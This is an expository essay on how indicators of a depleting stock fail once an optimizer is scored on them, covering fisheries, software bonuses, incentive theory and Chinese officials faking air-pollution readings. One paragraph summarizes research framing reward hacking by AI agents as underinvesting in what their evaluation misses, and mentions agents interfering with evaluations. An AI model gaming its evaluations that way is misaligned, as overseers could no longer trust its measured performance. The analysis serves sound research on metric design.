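# How degradation monitors fail once an optimizer is scored on them

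## Stocks, health indicators, and what changes when an indicator is scored

A degradation monitor indicates whether something that future returns depend on is wearing out. Foresters estimate standing timber, fisheries agencies run trawl surveys, software teams count defects, and developers of machine-learning models retest skills that a model had before its latest round of training. People usually trust such an indicator because its past readings rose and fell with the condition of the forest or the fishery. But once someone's pay, licence or promotion depends on the reading, that person has a reason to change it that did not exist when the indicator was checked. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, and evaluation researchers call it Campbell's law.

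### Stock and flow

In *Thinking in Systems*, the systems scientist Donella Meadows describes a stock as an accumulation that has built up over time, such as the water in a bathtub, the wood in a forest or a person's reserve of good will, and flows as whatever fills or drains it. Growth, harvests and repairs in a given period are flows. The stocks that call for a degradation monitor persist from one period to the next, can grow or run down, and support later returns. *The Effect of Fishing on Fish*, part of a manual from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), sets out one question about the stock and one about the flow for working fisheries biologists: how much fish the area holds, and how much boats can take every year without harming its ability to yield that amount again.

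Suppose a lake holds 1,000 tonnes of fish, and breeding and growth add 100 tonnes a year. A fleet can land 100 tonnes a year indefinitely. But suppose it lands 110 tonnes in the first year and 10 tonnes more each year after that. In the fifth year it lands 150 tonnes and leaves 850 in the lake. In the tenth it lands 200 and leaves 450, and in the thirteenth it lands 230 and leaves 90. In the fourteenth year the fleet tries to land 240 tonnes, but the lake holds only 190, including that year's growth. Anyone who judged the fishery by its catch would have seen thirteen years of steady improvement while the stock was running out.

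Real regrowth varies with population density. In Meadows's account, a crowded population barely reproduces, a thinned one reproduces faster because each fish has more food and room, and a very sparse one slows down again because the fish cannot find each other. The faster reproduction in the middle phase makes the decline harder to see for longer. In her simulated fishery, the harvest grows exponentially for decades while the fish population falls. What happens next depends on how well the boats catch scarce fish. In one run, the fleet and the fish population settle into balance. A slight gain in efficiency, such as sonar might bring, makes both oscillate, and a larger gain wipes out nearly all the fish and the industry with them.

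### Putting a health indicator into the objective

An optimizer here is anyone or anything that chooses actions to raise a score, such as a firm, an official, a fleet or a learning algorithm. If the score includes only visible returns such as catch, revenue or features shipped, it rewards running the stock down. The gain from overfishing comes within the scoring window, the period over which someone judges the optimizer, and most of the loss comes later. This can go on for a long time because stocks change slowly. In Meadows's example, people can spend years pumping groundwater faster than it recharges before they damage the aquifer.

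So the designer of the objective also accounts for the health of the stock. Nobody can count all the fish in a sea, so the designer has to use a reading in place of the stock itself. Here *R* denotes the visible returns and *M* denotes the reading. Designers usually use *M* in one of three ways.

- **A weighted term.** The score becomes *R* + λ*M*, where λ sets how much a point of the reading is worth. A fleet might earn a bonus for each point on a survey index.
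- **A minimum threshold.** The optimizer may pursue *R* freely as long as *M* ≥ *c*. A regulator might open the season only if the index stands above a limit.
- **A gate.** The reading decides who or what goes forward: which manager gets promoted, which contractor keeps the contract, which version of a model survives to the next round.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) cover all three in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a short paper that classifies the ways optimizing a metric goes wrong. Their basic case is a regulator who permits only states where the metric is above a threshold. They model an incentive by adding the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goal, and they mention selection across generations as a further form of pressure.

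Each way of scoring an indicator puts pressure in a different place. A weighted term rewards every extra point, whatever its source. A threshold gives no reward for improving a reading that is already safe, but a large one for raising a reading that would otherwise fall just short. A gate can do damage even when nobody tries to influence the reading, because some candidates will pass only through lucky measurements. Usually, though, people do try to influence it. HEPI's *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from a British higher-education think tank, describes academics who manage their publication portfolios, adjust their research topics to what they think journals will publish, bargain over promotion criteria and optimize their teaching indicators. Some of this behavior is self-defense in a demanding system.

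An indicator is scored if its reading affects the optimizer's reward, penalty, permission or selection. A published chart that nobody acts on is unscored, but it becomes scored when a minister starts dismissing people because of its readings.

### What moves the reading

The stock is only one cause of an indicator's reading, though people treat the reading as a report on the stock. For example, a survey index is the average catch of a research net at fixed stations. It depends on the number of fish, but also on water temperature, the season and the condition of the net. The fleet can affect it too. A fleet that wanted a better number could release hatchery fish beside the stations the week before the survey. That would be a cosmetic action, one that improves the reading without improving the stock.

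While the index was unscored, no fleet had a reason to release fish beside the stations. The number released was zero in every year of the historical record, so no analysis of that record could have found its effect. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general case, in which an agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that was unobserved or constant in the structure the regulator first considered. A close correlation over twenty unscored years is good evidence about those years and the incentives fleets had then. Once the season's opening depends on the index, fleets begin releasing fish, and they do so at the worst time, because a higher reading helps them most when the stock is low.

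The correlation can also break down without deliberate manipulation. If a metric equals the goal plus random noise, selecting the highest readings also selects for errors that inflate them, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. Optimization can also push a system into conditions that nobody observed when fitting the relationship. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low above its design tolerance, so that measured wind no longer predicts damage in severe storms. The intervention can also change the relationship, as when enough windmills in one place alter the wind that the builders' model was meant to predict. Only their remaining category, which they call adversarial, requires an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's. In practice these mechanisms often occur together.

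### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Around 1970, the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, helped to show that the British public's demand for money had followed incomes and interest rates in a fairly stable way. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the Bank used this as an argument for lifting direct controls on bank lending, since a stable relationship would let interest rates alone keep money growth in check. After the new regime began in 1971, banks competed for deposits so fiercely that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. Broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Its estimated relationship with them broke down within a couple of years, while the relationship for narrow money held up.

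Goodhart also saw demand-for-money relationships break down in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst breakdown was almost always in the aggregate that the central bank had chosen. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a throwaway line based on limited observation and connects it to the Lucas critique, the argument that changing the method of control changes the behavior of the people under control. The relationship that British policymakers had relied on broke down because banks were responding to new rules, not because they were earning bonuses on the money supply. Goodhart's law in its original form therefore doesn't require cheating, although he adds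 that authorities who have set a target may ignore manipulation so they can claim success.

Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist who worked on the evaluation of public programs, made cheating central to his version. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) states two laws in one sentence: the more heavily people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it becomes to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell called his evidence predominantly anecdotal, but he gave specific cases. Police departments under pressure over clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, corrupted the indicator by leaving complaints unrecorded or by waiting to record them until they had solved the crimes. The justice system itself was corrupted too. Campbell cites research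 by Skolnick on burglars caught in the act, who could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some they had probably not committed.

Scoring an optimizer on a degradation monitor can cause two separate losses. The reading can stop tracking the stock while the stock itself continues much as before, which is the only loss Goodhart's statement covers. Effort spent on improving the reading can also harm the stock, either directly or by taking time and money away from its upkeep.

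The short version that most people quote comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following Hoskin (1996), who in *The 'awful idea of accountability'* had already extended Goodhart's remark to every measure that becomes a target. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one. This can happen even if nobody cheats and the students learn more.

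Strathern's sentence, taken literally, is too strong because it implies that scoring an indicator always ruins it. It omits Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's point that heavier use brings heavier pressure. Campbell noted that the American cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to distortion even though it was an established part of political decision-making, and he wanted researchers to study how such indicators were set up.

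In *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss*, Newton (2011) applied the argument to a natural stock, which none of the three was writing about. He used the Red List Index, which summarizes changes in species' risk of extinction. He argued that if governments adopt the index as a target, this could influence which conservation work they pay for and how assessors carry out the Red List assessments behind it. Newton was warning about incentives and did not measure any distortion.

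### Error, drift and the test of tracking

Many indicators are poor for reasons unrelated to scoring. Campbell points out that psychologists have long distinguished constant error, or bias, from variable error, or unreliability. A survey net that lets a third of the fish through its mesh understates the stock every year, but its catch still rises and falls with the stock. Bad weather scatters the readings, and more hauls average the scatter out. Neither comparing catches across years nor adding hauls fixes a scored indicator that the fleet has learned to influence. Extra hauls beside the hatchery fish make the estimate more precise, but it is still not an estimate of the stock.

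An indicator can also go out of date with no optimizer involved. If warming water moves the fish north of the survey stations, the index will fall even though the stock is still healthy. Separating this from the effects of scoring requires a comparison like the one in Goodhart's account of money. The oil shock, the jump in inflation and the property boom and bust of the early 1970s would have weakened many monetary relationships anyway. But the aggregates chosen for control fared worse than the others through the same upheavals, which pointed to control as a separate cause.

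That comparison has a weakness, because central banks had picked whichever aggregate had looked most stable until then, and some of that stability was probably luck. But if luck were the only cause, the chosen aggregate's relationship should have fallen back toward the average of its rivals, whereas Goodhart remembered it regularly becoming the worst of them.

An indicator tracks its stock if it moves when the stock moves under the current policy, not only under the old one. This can be tested after scoring begins by comparing the indicator with an independent reading of the stock, meaning one that the optimizer cannot influence and gains nothing from. Agreement on changes matters more than agreement on levels, because a constant bias is harmless for this purpose. The comparison has to run long enough for a slow stock to move.

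Campbell's account of a school experiment in Texarkana shows why an indicator's earlier record cannot establish whether it still works once people are scored on it. Private contractors taught underachieving pupils and were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to items on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was higher scores on that test, which they had delivered. Campbell thought that such tests might well be valuable indicators under ordinary teaching but lose their value once scores became the goal.

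Sometimes nobody can run the comparison. In Campbell's example, the police departments kept the only record of citizens' complaints, so a rising clearance rate could mean that officers were solving more crimes or that they were recording fewer complaints.

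## A model of how scoring separates the indicator from the stock

A small model can show how far a reading moves away from its stock once an optimizer is scored on that reading, and what the distance depends on. The model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result, although economists have worked out more general versions of its parts. It assumes that the reading equals the part of the stock visible so far plus whatever cosmetic action has added.

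### Step 1: a required reading

A lake holds 100 units of fish. A fleet may fish as long as the survey reading at the end of the season is at least 60. Each unit landed earns the fleet *p* and lowers the stock by 1. The fleet can also add *m* units to the reading by releasing hatchery fish beside the survey stations. This costs 0.1*m*², so each extra unit costs more than the one before.

An honest fleet lands 40 units. A fleet that uses cosmetic action to add *m* units to the reading can land 40 + *m*, because each added unit allows one more unit of catch. Its profit is *p*(40 + *m*) − 0.1*m*². One more unit of *m* brings in *p* and costs about 0.2*m*, so the fleet increases *m* until the two are equal, at *m* = 5*p*.

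| Price *p* | Cosmetic action *m* | Harvest | Stock left | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| 3 | 15 | 55 | 45 | 60 |
| 5 | 25 | 65 | 35 | 60 |
| 12 | 60 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

When the price rises from 3 to 5, the lake loses another 10 units and the reading does not change. Someone who plotted the survey over several years of rising prices would think the fishery was stable. The rule still helps at moderate prices, because a fleet with no rule would take all 100 units.

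Cosmetic action also defeats the rule in a bad year, when the regulator most needs it. If the season starts with a stock of only 55 units, an accurate reading would keep the lake closed. At a price of 3, the fleet spends 22.50 on hatchery fish to raise the reading by 15 units, then lands 10 units and earns 30. The stock again ends at 45.

A regulator who knew the price and the cost of cosmetic action could compensate by requiring a higher reading. If the required reading is 75 and the price is 3, the fleet still adds 15 units to the reading, lands 40 and leaves 60. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) has a similar result for linear classifiers, which accept anyone whose weighted features add up to at least a threshold. If gaming is the only way to raise a score, the best rule raises the threshold by exactly the amount that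 gaming can add. In the lake, however, the correction works only while the price stays at 3. At a price of 5, the stock falls to 50 under the same requirement, and a fleet that adds nothing to the reading may land only 25 units at any price.

Some of the trouble comes from the cutoff at 60. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmstrom, 2018), Bengt Holmström's Nobel lecture, gives a familiar example. Salespeople with a monthly target push sales into the next month if they have already reached the target or have no hope of reaching it. Paying the same commission on every sale removes that incentive, because each sale earns the same regardless of earlier sales. But a constant rate still rewards fake units as well as real ones.

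### Step 2: a stock that recovers slowly

A software team earns a bonus of *w* for each point by which it raises an index of the codebase's health. It can do real repair, *r*, by reworking badly structured code, or take cosmetic action, *m*, by relabeling defects as feature requests. Each costs the team half its square in effort. Repair pays off slowly, so only a fraction *d* of it shows in the index within the scoring window. The team therefore maximizes

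*w*(*dr* + *m*) − *r*²/2 − *m*²/2,

which gives *r* = *dw* and *m* = *w*. The index rises by *d*²*w* from repair and by *w* from relabeling, so the real share of the rise is *d*²/(1 + *d*²). That is 50% if all the repair shows in time (*d* = 1), 20% if half of it does, and under 4% if a fifth of it does. The square appears because slowness has two effects: the team does less repair, and less of the repair it does is visible.

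With *d* = 0.2 and a bonus of 10 per point, the team does 2 points of repair and 10 of relabeling, and the index rises by 10.4. The codebase eventually improves by 2 points, about a fifth of the rise that the company paid for. The team spends 52 units of effort, 50 of them on relabeling. Doubling the bonus doubles the repair to 4 points and quadruples the effort to 208, but repair still accounts for less than 4% of the index's rise.

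Holmstrom works through the same structure for the case where real and cosmetic effort raise the measure equally. A bonus equal to the full value of the work brings real effort to its ideal level. A slightly smaller bonus loses almost none of the value of real effort and reduces wasted cosmetic effort, so the best bonus is always below full value. Suppose a point of repair is worth 10 to the software company, which ends up paying for all the team's effort, directly or indirectly. The best bonus is then 5 if all of the repair shows at once and about 1.9 if only a fifth of it does. If only a fifth shows at once, any bonus above about 3.8 leaves the company worse off than paying none.

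Economists distinguish this problem from noise. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two parameters, its distortion and its risk. The team's index has no random error, so averaging more readings would not improve it. Its only defect is that it rewards a different mix of work from the one the company wants. The fraction *d*²/(1 + *d*²) measures how closely the two mixes match. It is the squared cosine of the angle between the direction the company values (repair only) and the direction the index rewards (*d* for repair, 1 for relabeling). It is also the largest share of the best possible surplus that the company can get with a bonus on this index.

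Holmström reads the Wells Fargo scandal in these terms. The bank pressed branch managers to sell more products to existing customers, tightened the goals and measured performance daily. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. These empty accounts raised measured sales but brought in only about $2.6 million. The bank paid $185 million in penalties, and Holmström judges that the damage to its reputation cost far more. The bank's reputation was a stock, and the cosmetic action of opening these accounts depleted it, which is worse than anything the software team does in the model.

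### When upkeep and the score compete for the same hours

The software team's bonus never reduces repair, because relabeling doesn't make repair harder. But real teams have limited time, so relabeling can take time away from repair. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard theory of this problem. In it, an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. If the tasks draw on the same attention, paying more for one gives the worker a reason to attend less to the others.

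Leaving risk aside, the best reward on a measured task in the model is *B*₁ − *B*₂(*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂). Here *B*₁ is the value of an extra unit of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of an extra unit of unmeasured work, and *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If an extra unit of output is worth 1 and displaces half a unit of upkeep worth 1.50 per unit, the best reward for output is 0.25. If upkeep is worth more than 2 per unit, the best reward is negative.

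In the extreme case, a worker only chooses how to divide attention between tasks. Suppose the software team has ten hours a week and a flat salary, and is content to divide the hours as the company asks. An hour of repair adds *d* to the index within the window, and an hour of relabeling adds 1. If *d* is below 1, any bonus on the index, however small, moves all ten hours to relabeling. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a similar result for a home-remodeling contractor. When the job is worthless without courtesy and attention to detail, and nobody can measure these, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time, even if time is easy to measure and the contractor doesn't mind risk.

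They also apply the theory to a stock. A worker uses a machine both to produce output, which the firm can measure, and to preserve the machine's value, which it can't. If the firm owns the machine, the best contract pays a fixed wage, because a piece rate would lead the worker to neglect it. If the worker owns the machine, the firm can safely offer strong rewards for output, because the worker also bears any loss in the machine's value. They point to fast-food chains in which franchisees kept at least 90% of each additional dollar of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't show that ownership causes it, because people who buy a franchise may differ from people who take a salaried job.

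A degradation monitor seems to supply the measure of wear that account lacks, which would let the firm reward care of the machine as well as output. This works to the extent that workers can't improve the reading with less effort than it takes to look after the machine.

Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that an agent divides a finite budget of effort among many aspects of quality and that its evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the agent puts too little effort into the uncovered aspects whenever the evaluation influences its behavior at all. For each aspect they compute a distortion index, the weight in the agent's effective objective divided by the weight in the designer's. If the evaluation accounts for 80% of the agent's objective, every uncovered aspect has an index of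 0.2. The problem worsens as an agent gets more tools, because new aspects arise from pairs of tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. Unless the resources for evaluation grow with the square of the number of tools, the fraction of aspects covered falls toward zero.

Wang and Huang's proof concerns gaps in coverage and assumes that the evaluation measures the covered aspects accurately. In their model, adding a health indicator would close one of these gaps, but in the software example the team manipulates the added indicator. Wang and Huang address interference with the evaluation only in a conjecture about more capable agents.

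### Step 3: sites that differ in their ability to game

So far there has been one optimizer, and a designer who knew its costs could have worked out the cosmetic part and subtracted it. With many optimizers that usually fails. Suppose a ministry funds forest districts according to a timber-health reading, with weight *w*. Districts differ in how easily they can tidy up the sample plots before an inspection, so a district with gaming ability *g* adds *wg* to its reading. If gaming ability is unrelated to the condition of the forest, the share of the variance in readings that comes from the stock is

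*V*/(*V* + *w*²*G*),

where *V* is the variance of the stock across districts and *G* the variance of gaming ability. With *V* = 100 and *G* = 25, the share is 1 when the weight is zero. It falls to 0.8 at a weight of 1, to 0.5 at 2 and to 0.2 at 4. At that last weight, four-fifths of the difference between districts reflects how good they are at preparing for inspections.

The loss comes from the differences between districts. If every district added exactly 20 points, the ministry could subtract 20 and lose nothing.

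The formula also assumes that healthy and unhealthy districts are equally good at gaming, and they may not be. A district with a failing forest has more reason to game its readings. If the correlation between stock and gaming ability is −0.8, then at a weight of 4 the correlation between readings and stocks is about −0.45, so the districts that look healthier are on average in worse condition.

### Committing to underuse the data

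This part of the model follows *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), in which Frankel and Kartik asked how strongly a decision-maker should respond to data that people can manipulate. In their model, the decision-maker wants each person's allocation to match that person's true quality. The data equal true quality plus a term that grows with the weight the decision-maker puts on the data and with the person's gaming ability.

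In their numerical example, true quality and gaming ability vary equally and independently. A naive designer studies data from before the rule existed, finds that the data predict quality perfectly, and sets the weight at 1. People then game the rule, and a new regression supports a weight of only 0.5. At 0.5 they game less, so the next regression supports 0.8, then about 0.61, then 0.73. The weight settles at 0.68, which is the best fit to the data it produces.

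Frankel and Kartik prove that the designer should stop short of that point. In the example, the best weight is 0.59, not 0.68. At 0.68 the designer is already making the best use of the data, so lowering the weight slightly does almost no harm to that use. It also reduces gaming, which improves the data appreciably. Going from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts the average squared error from about 0.32 to 0.29. Under the naive weight of 1, the error is at least 1, no better than ignoring the data.

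The improvement is modest in this example, and it depends on the designer keeping a promise to use a weight of 0.59. Once people have responded to that weight, their data justify a weight of 0.74, and the designer will be tempted to switch. If people expect the switch, they game accordingly and the benefit disappears. Competition makes the promise even harder to keep. Frankel and Kartik note that one college among many gains nothing by underusing test scores, because applicants don't change how they prepare for a single college.

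The result also may not apply to a stock, because in their main model all manipulation is useless and the designer wants only accuracy. They acknowledge that a designer who also wants more of the measured activity will choose a higher weight, possibly above 0.68. The owner of a forest wants upkeep as well as information about the forest, and a lower weight gives less upkeep. So the weight that keeps the indicator most informative may not leave the stock in the best condition.

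### The four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant named four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The model contains three of them and needs one extra assumption for the fourth.

**Regressional.** Selecting on a high reading also selects for whatever else raised it. Suppose stock and gaming ability are both normally distributed across the forest districts. A district that reads 20 points above average then has a stock about 10 points above average at a weight of 2, and 4 points above at a weight of 4. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this variant seems the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the right correction, but the ministry may not know how widely gaming ability varies, which the correction requires. Correcting is harder if there are rare, very skillful gamers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes a measure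 that equals the goal plus a discrepancy. The damage is weak if the discrepancy is normally distributed. But if extreme discrepancies are common enough, following a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then higher readings go with lower values of the goal among the top readings.

**Extremal** failure occurs outside the range of past conditions. To show it in the lake, suppose also that once the stock falls below 60, the remaining fish crowd around the survey stations, so the index never reads less than 60. If the stock had never been that low before, the index would match the stock perfectly in the historical record. A fleet could then empty the lake under the rule without releasing any hatchery fish. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation.

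In the **causal** case, an intervention breaks the link between the reading and the goal. Releasing hatchery fish and relabeling defects are examples of what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. The link can also weaken when someone acts on a shared cause of the reading and the goal, or on a step between them. If a teacher trains general test-taking skill, two tests that used to agree closely may agree less, even though nobody has falsified either. Careful control of a stock can likewise make an indicator less informative without any gaming.

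**Adversarial.** The optimization pressure comes from other people pursuing their own goals, usually through one of the other three mechanisms. The fleet wanted fish before the rule existed and manipulates the reading to get around the rule. The software team had no reason to relabel defects until the company offered a bonus. Manheim and Garrabrant call the fleet's case adversarial misalignment and the software team's a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

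The distinction affects the choice of remedy. A regulator can correct for chance errors once and keep the correction, or extend the survey to conditions the old record didn't cover. But an optimizer can respond to the correction, as people do in Frankel and Kartik's example each time the designer changes the weight.

### When scoring still helps the stock

In the model, the indicator often stops tracking the stock without the stock being lost. The lake ends with 45 units when the fleet games the rule, and with none when there is no rule. The software team does a little repair with the bonus and none without it.

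Scoring does the most good when cosmetic action is expensive. If its cost in the lake model is ten times higher, at *m*², then at a price of 3 the fleet cosmetically adds only 1.5 units to the reading and leaves a stock of 58.5 in the water. For the software team, when relabeling costs ten times as much, real improvement accounts for 29% of the index's rise at *d* = 0.2, up from under 4%. If repairs also show in the index immediately, the share is 91%.

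Those gradual improvements depend on each additional unit of an action costing more than the last. If every unit costs the same, the optimizer puts everything into whichever action moves the score most per unit of cost. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* derives this for people who face a linear classifier. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a rule can encourage improvement only if some real improvement is more cost-efficient than every way of gaming. If a fifth of the repair is visible by the time of scoring, the team would do repairs only if cosmetic action cost more than five times as much per unit. A longer scoring window lowers that threshold because more of the repair is visible.

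A modest weight helps even with rising costs, and for the same reason. In the software example, repair grows in proportion to the bonus, while wasted effort grows with its square. In the forest districts, the variance from gaming also grows with the square of the weight. The first few points of weight therefore add upkeep with little waste or variance, but later points add more of each. Rotating the scored indicators is one way to keep the expected weight on each low.

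The designer can also leave the indicator alone and reduce the reward for depleting the stock. Holmstrom concludes from the multitask model that when quality is hard to measure, an employer can encourage it by paying less for quantity. In the lake, a tax of 2 on each unit landed cuts the fleet's net price from 5 to 3. The fleet then releases fewer hatchery fish, and the stock ends at 45 instead of 35.

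## Interfering with the measurement: air-quality monitors in China

Air quality changes faster than most conditions that need a degradation monitor. Factories, boilers and cars add particles to the air, and wind and rain clear most of them within days. A city that fakes its readings this winter doesn't start next winter with dirtier air, whereas an overfished lake starts the next season with fewer fish. The Chinese case therefore can't show a stock running out while its readings stay good. But it shows in unusual detail how readings stop matching the condition they measure, because the central government blocked officials' methods of improving the readings one by one, and satellites provided a separate estimate throughout.

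### Blue-sky days

China's central government has ranked major cities on their environmental performance every year since 1989, and from 2000 it required 113 of them to report air quality daily. Each city reported an index based on whichever of three pollutants was worst that day: sulfur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide or PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across). A day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day".

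*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) gives the scoring rule for 2006 to 2010. A city got all 20 points for air quality if at least 85% of days were blue-sky days, none if fewer than 30% were, and a proportionate score in between. Within that range, each extra blue-sky day was worth about a tenth of a point, and days beyond about 310 a year added nothing. A day with an air pollution index of 101 counted the same as a day at 300. According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data*, by Chen, Jin and colleagues, a city also needed 80% blue-sky days to qualify for a national model-city award from 2003, and 85% from 2007.

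These scores affected careers. Ghanem and Zhang cite evidence that a mayor's chances of promotion depended on both economic growth and environmental performance, though growth remained the higher priority. The city governments collected their own pollution data and sent it to Beijing, where nobody checked it against an independent source.

### Too many near misses on the right side

Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily concentrations of all three pollutants for the 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. Pollution depends partly on weather, which no city controls, so days just under the cut-off should be about as common as days just over it. If officials slightly lower the readings that narrowly exceed the cut-off, the number of days will drop suddenly just above it.

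They found a statistically significant drop for PM10 in 61 cities, or 55% of those they tested, compared with the 5% or so expected by chance. They found no such pattern for sulfur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which seldom kept a city from recording a blue-sky day. A second test, which compared similar cities, suggested that misreporting was more likely when the wind was low and visibility was good, so residents had little reason to doubt a good reading.

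Officials could lower a city's reported PM10 without inventing numbers. A daily average required only 12 hours of data, so they could discard the worst hours and blame faulty equipment.

The test distinguishes misreporting from a hurried cleanup. Some cities temporarily closed factories to reach their annual target, which can make days cluster below the cut-off. But no city can control its air precisely enough to produce a sharp break there. The test can't detect a city that subtracts the same amount every day, because that shifts all the readings without creating a break. Ghanem and Zhang thought such methods unlikely in practice. The arrival of automatic monitors suggests that cities had been hiding much more than days just over the cut-off.

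### Real-time monitors

Between 2012 and 2014 the central government automated the stations in three waves of cities. The instruments that measured PM10 stayed the same, but their readings now went to Beijing in real time. A daily average required 20 hours of data instead of 12, and the system raised an alert when readings from nearby stations diverged.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings from just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities, allowing for season and weather. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35% of the average level after automation. Satellite measurements of how much sunlight airborne particles blocked showed no jump.

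Cities could switch before their deadline, so some might have picked a season when pollution was about to fall. But the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the cities that waited for the deadline. Station readings also correlated more closely with the satellite measure after automation, so they were tracking air pollution better.

The size of the jump varied widely between cities. Among 74 cities with enough data to estimate separately, Greenstone and colleagues found a significant rise in 33, and in 12 of those it exceeded 75 micrograms. The city estimates averaged 28.2 micrograms in the version published in 2022, according to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). Underreporting was worse in more polluted cities, which had more pollution to conceal, and in poorer ones. Ghanem and Zhang had found the clearest breaks at the cut-off in richer cities.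 Both results could be right, because Ghanem and Zhang's test measures how confident one can be that a city altered readings that narrowly missed the cut-off, not how much pollution it concealed in total.

### Cotton, wet cloths and mist cannons

Once readings went straight to Beijing, officials who wanted a lower number had to change the air that entered the instrument. The environment ministry tried to prevent this in 2016 by having outside companies run the stations and barring local officials from entering.

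When a monitoring station in Xi'an moved to a new roof, an official kept the key and memorized the password. He and his colleagues then stuffed the station's samplers with cotton, according to a case summary on InforMEA, a UN-backed portal for environmental law. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) counts 28 instances in February and early March 2016. The official testified that the director of the district's environmental bureau had told them "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". One evening, the station's PM10 reading fell by 41% in three hours while the average at nearby stations rose by 14%. The national monitoring center noticed the low figures in an audit, and a court jailed five people for 15 to 22 months.

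The sentences did not end the practice. In Linfen, a heavily polluted city in Shanxi province, people tampered with six stations more than 100 times in the year from April 2017. *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation* (Zou, 2018) reports that the head of the city's environmental bureau had ordered an official to find ways to "beautify" the data, and that the people who did it got masks and helmets to hide their identity. They covered the samplers with wet cloths, according to China Daily's *Falsifying air quality data intolerable* (2018).

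Other methods looked more like ordinary work. Caixin's *What Bad Air?* (2018) describes two trucks that a city in Hunan province had bought to suppress dust, particularly at construction sites. During a bout of smog, their drivers sprayed mist mainly near two monitoring stations.

These cases don't show how common tampering was, because they include only people who got caught. The Xi'an station stood out because its readings moved differently from its neighbors'. A city that slightly lowered the readings at all its stations would have been harder to detect.

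### Cleaner air near the monitor

Officials could also actually reduce pollution, but only near the monitoring stations. The central government judged a city by the average of its stations' readings, so cutting pollution beside a station improved the city's score more than cutting it elsewhere.

*Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses satellite-based estimates of pollution across China to test whether cities did this. After automation, pollution near the monitors fell by 3.2% relative to areas farther away. A summary by the same researchers, *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), defines "near" as within 3 kilometers and adds that the two kinds of area had followed similar trends before automation. The citywide effect was small and statistically insignificant.

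In 121 policy documents, 72 cities openly set out measures specifically for areas near monitors, such as limits on coal use and traffic. Satellite heat readings showed that industrial activity became 10.1% less likely within 3 kilometers of a monitor, relative to unmonitored areas. Humidity near the monitors also rose, as it would if people were spraying water there.

People who lived near a monitor breathed cleaner air, but the station average became a less accurate measure of the city's air. The benefits went disproportionately to richer, urban residents.

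Yang and colleagues also found larger gaps in air quality between monitored and unmonitored areas in cities that had manipulated their data under the old system. This is the best evidence that officials replaced false reporting with cleaning up around the monitors. If automation had led all cities to do this equally, the gaps should have been no larger in cities with a record of false reporting.

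### Contracts for the monitors' operators

When the ministry handed the stations to outside companies in 2016, it took several precautions against local influence. It divided the country into 12 lots and gave six companies two lots each, usually splitting a province between different operators. The ministry chose the companies and paid their operating costs. But a city could hire its assigned company for other work, such as equipping extra monitoring stations in industrial zones.

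Fisman, Wang and Ye (2025), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, collected 431 contracts between local environmental bureaus and the six companies from 2015 to 2018. They compared each city's dealings with its assigned company to its dealings with the other five. Among pairs of cities and companies that did any business in those years, the chance of a contract in a given quarter was 12.5% in 2015. After the reform, the chance for the assigned company rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the others. The assigned companies had been slightly less likely than the others to win contracts before 2016, and the rise began as soon as they took over the stations.

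After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported 3.3% to 5% less pollution, depending on the measure. Satellite-based estimates for the surrounding 10 kilometers showed no significant change. The station readings fell just after the first contract and showed no sign of declining in the months before.

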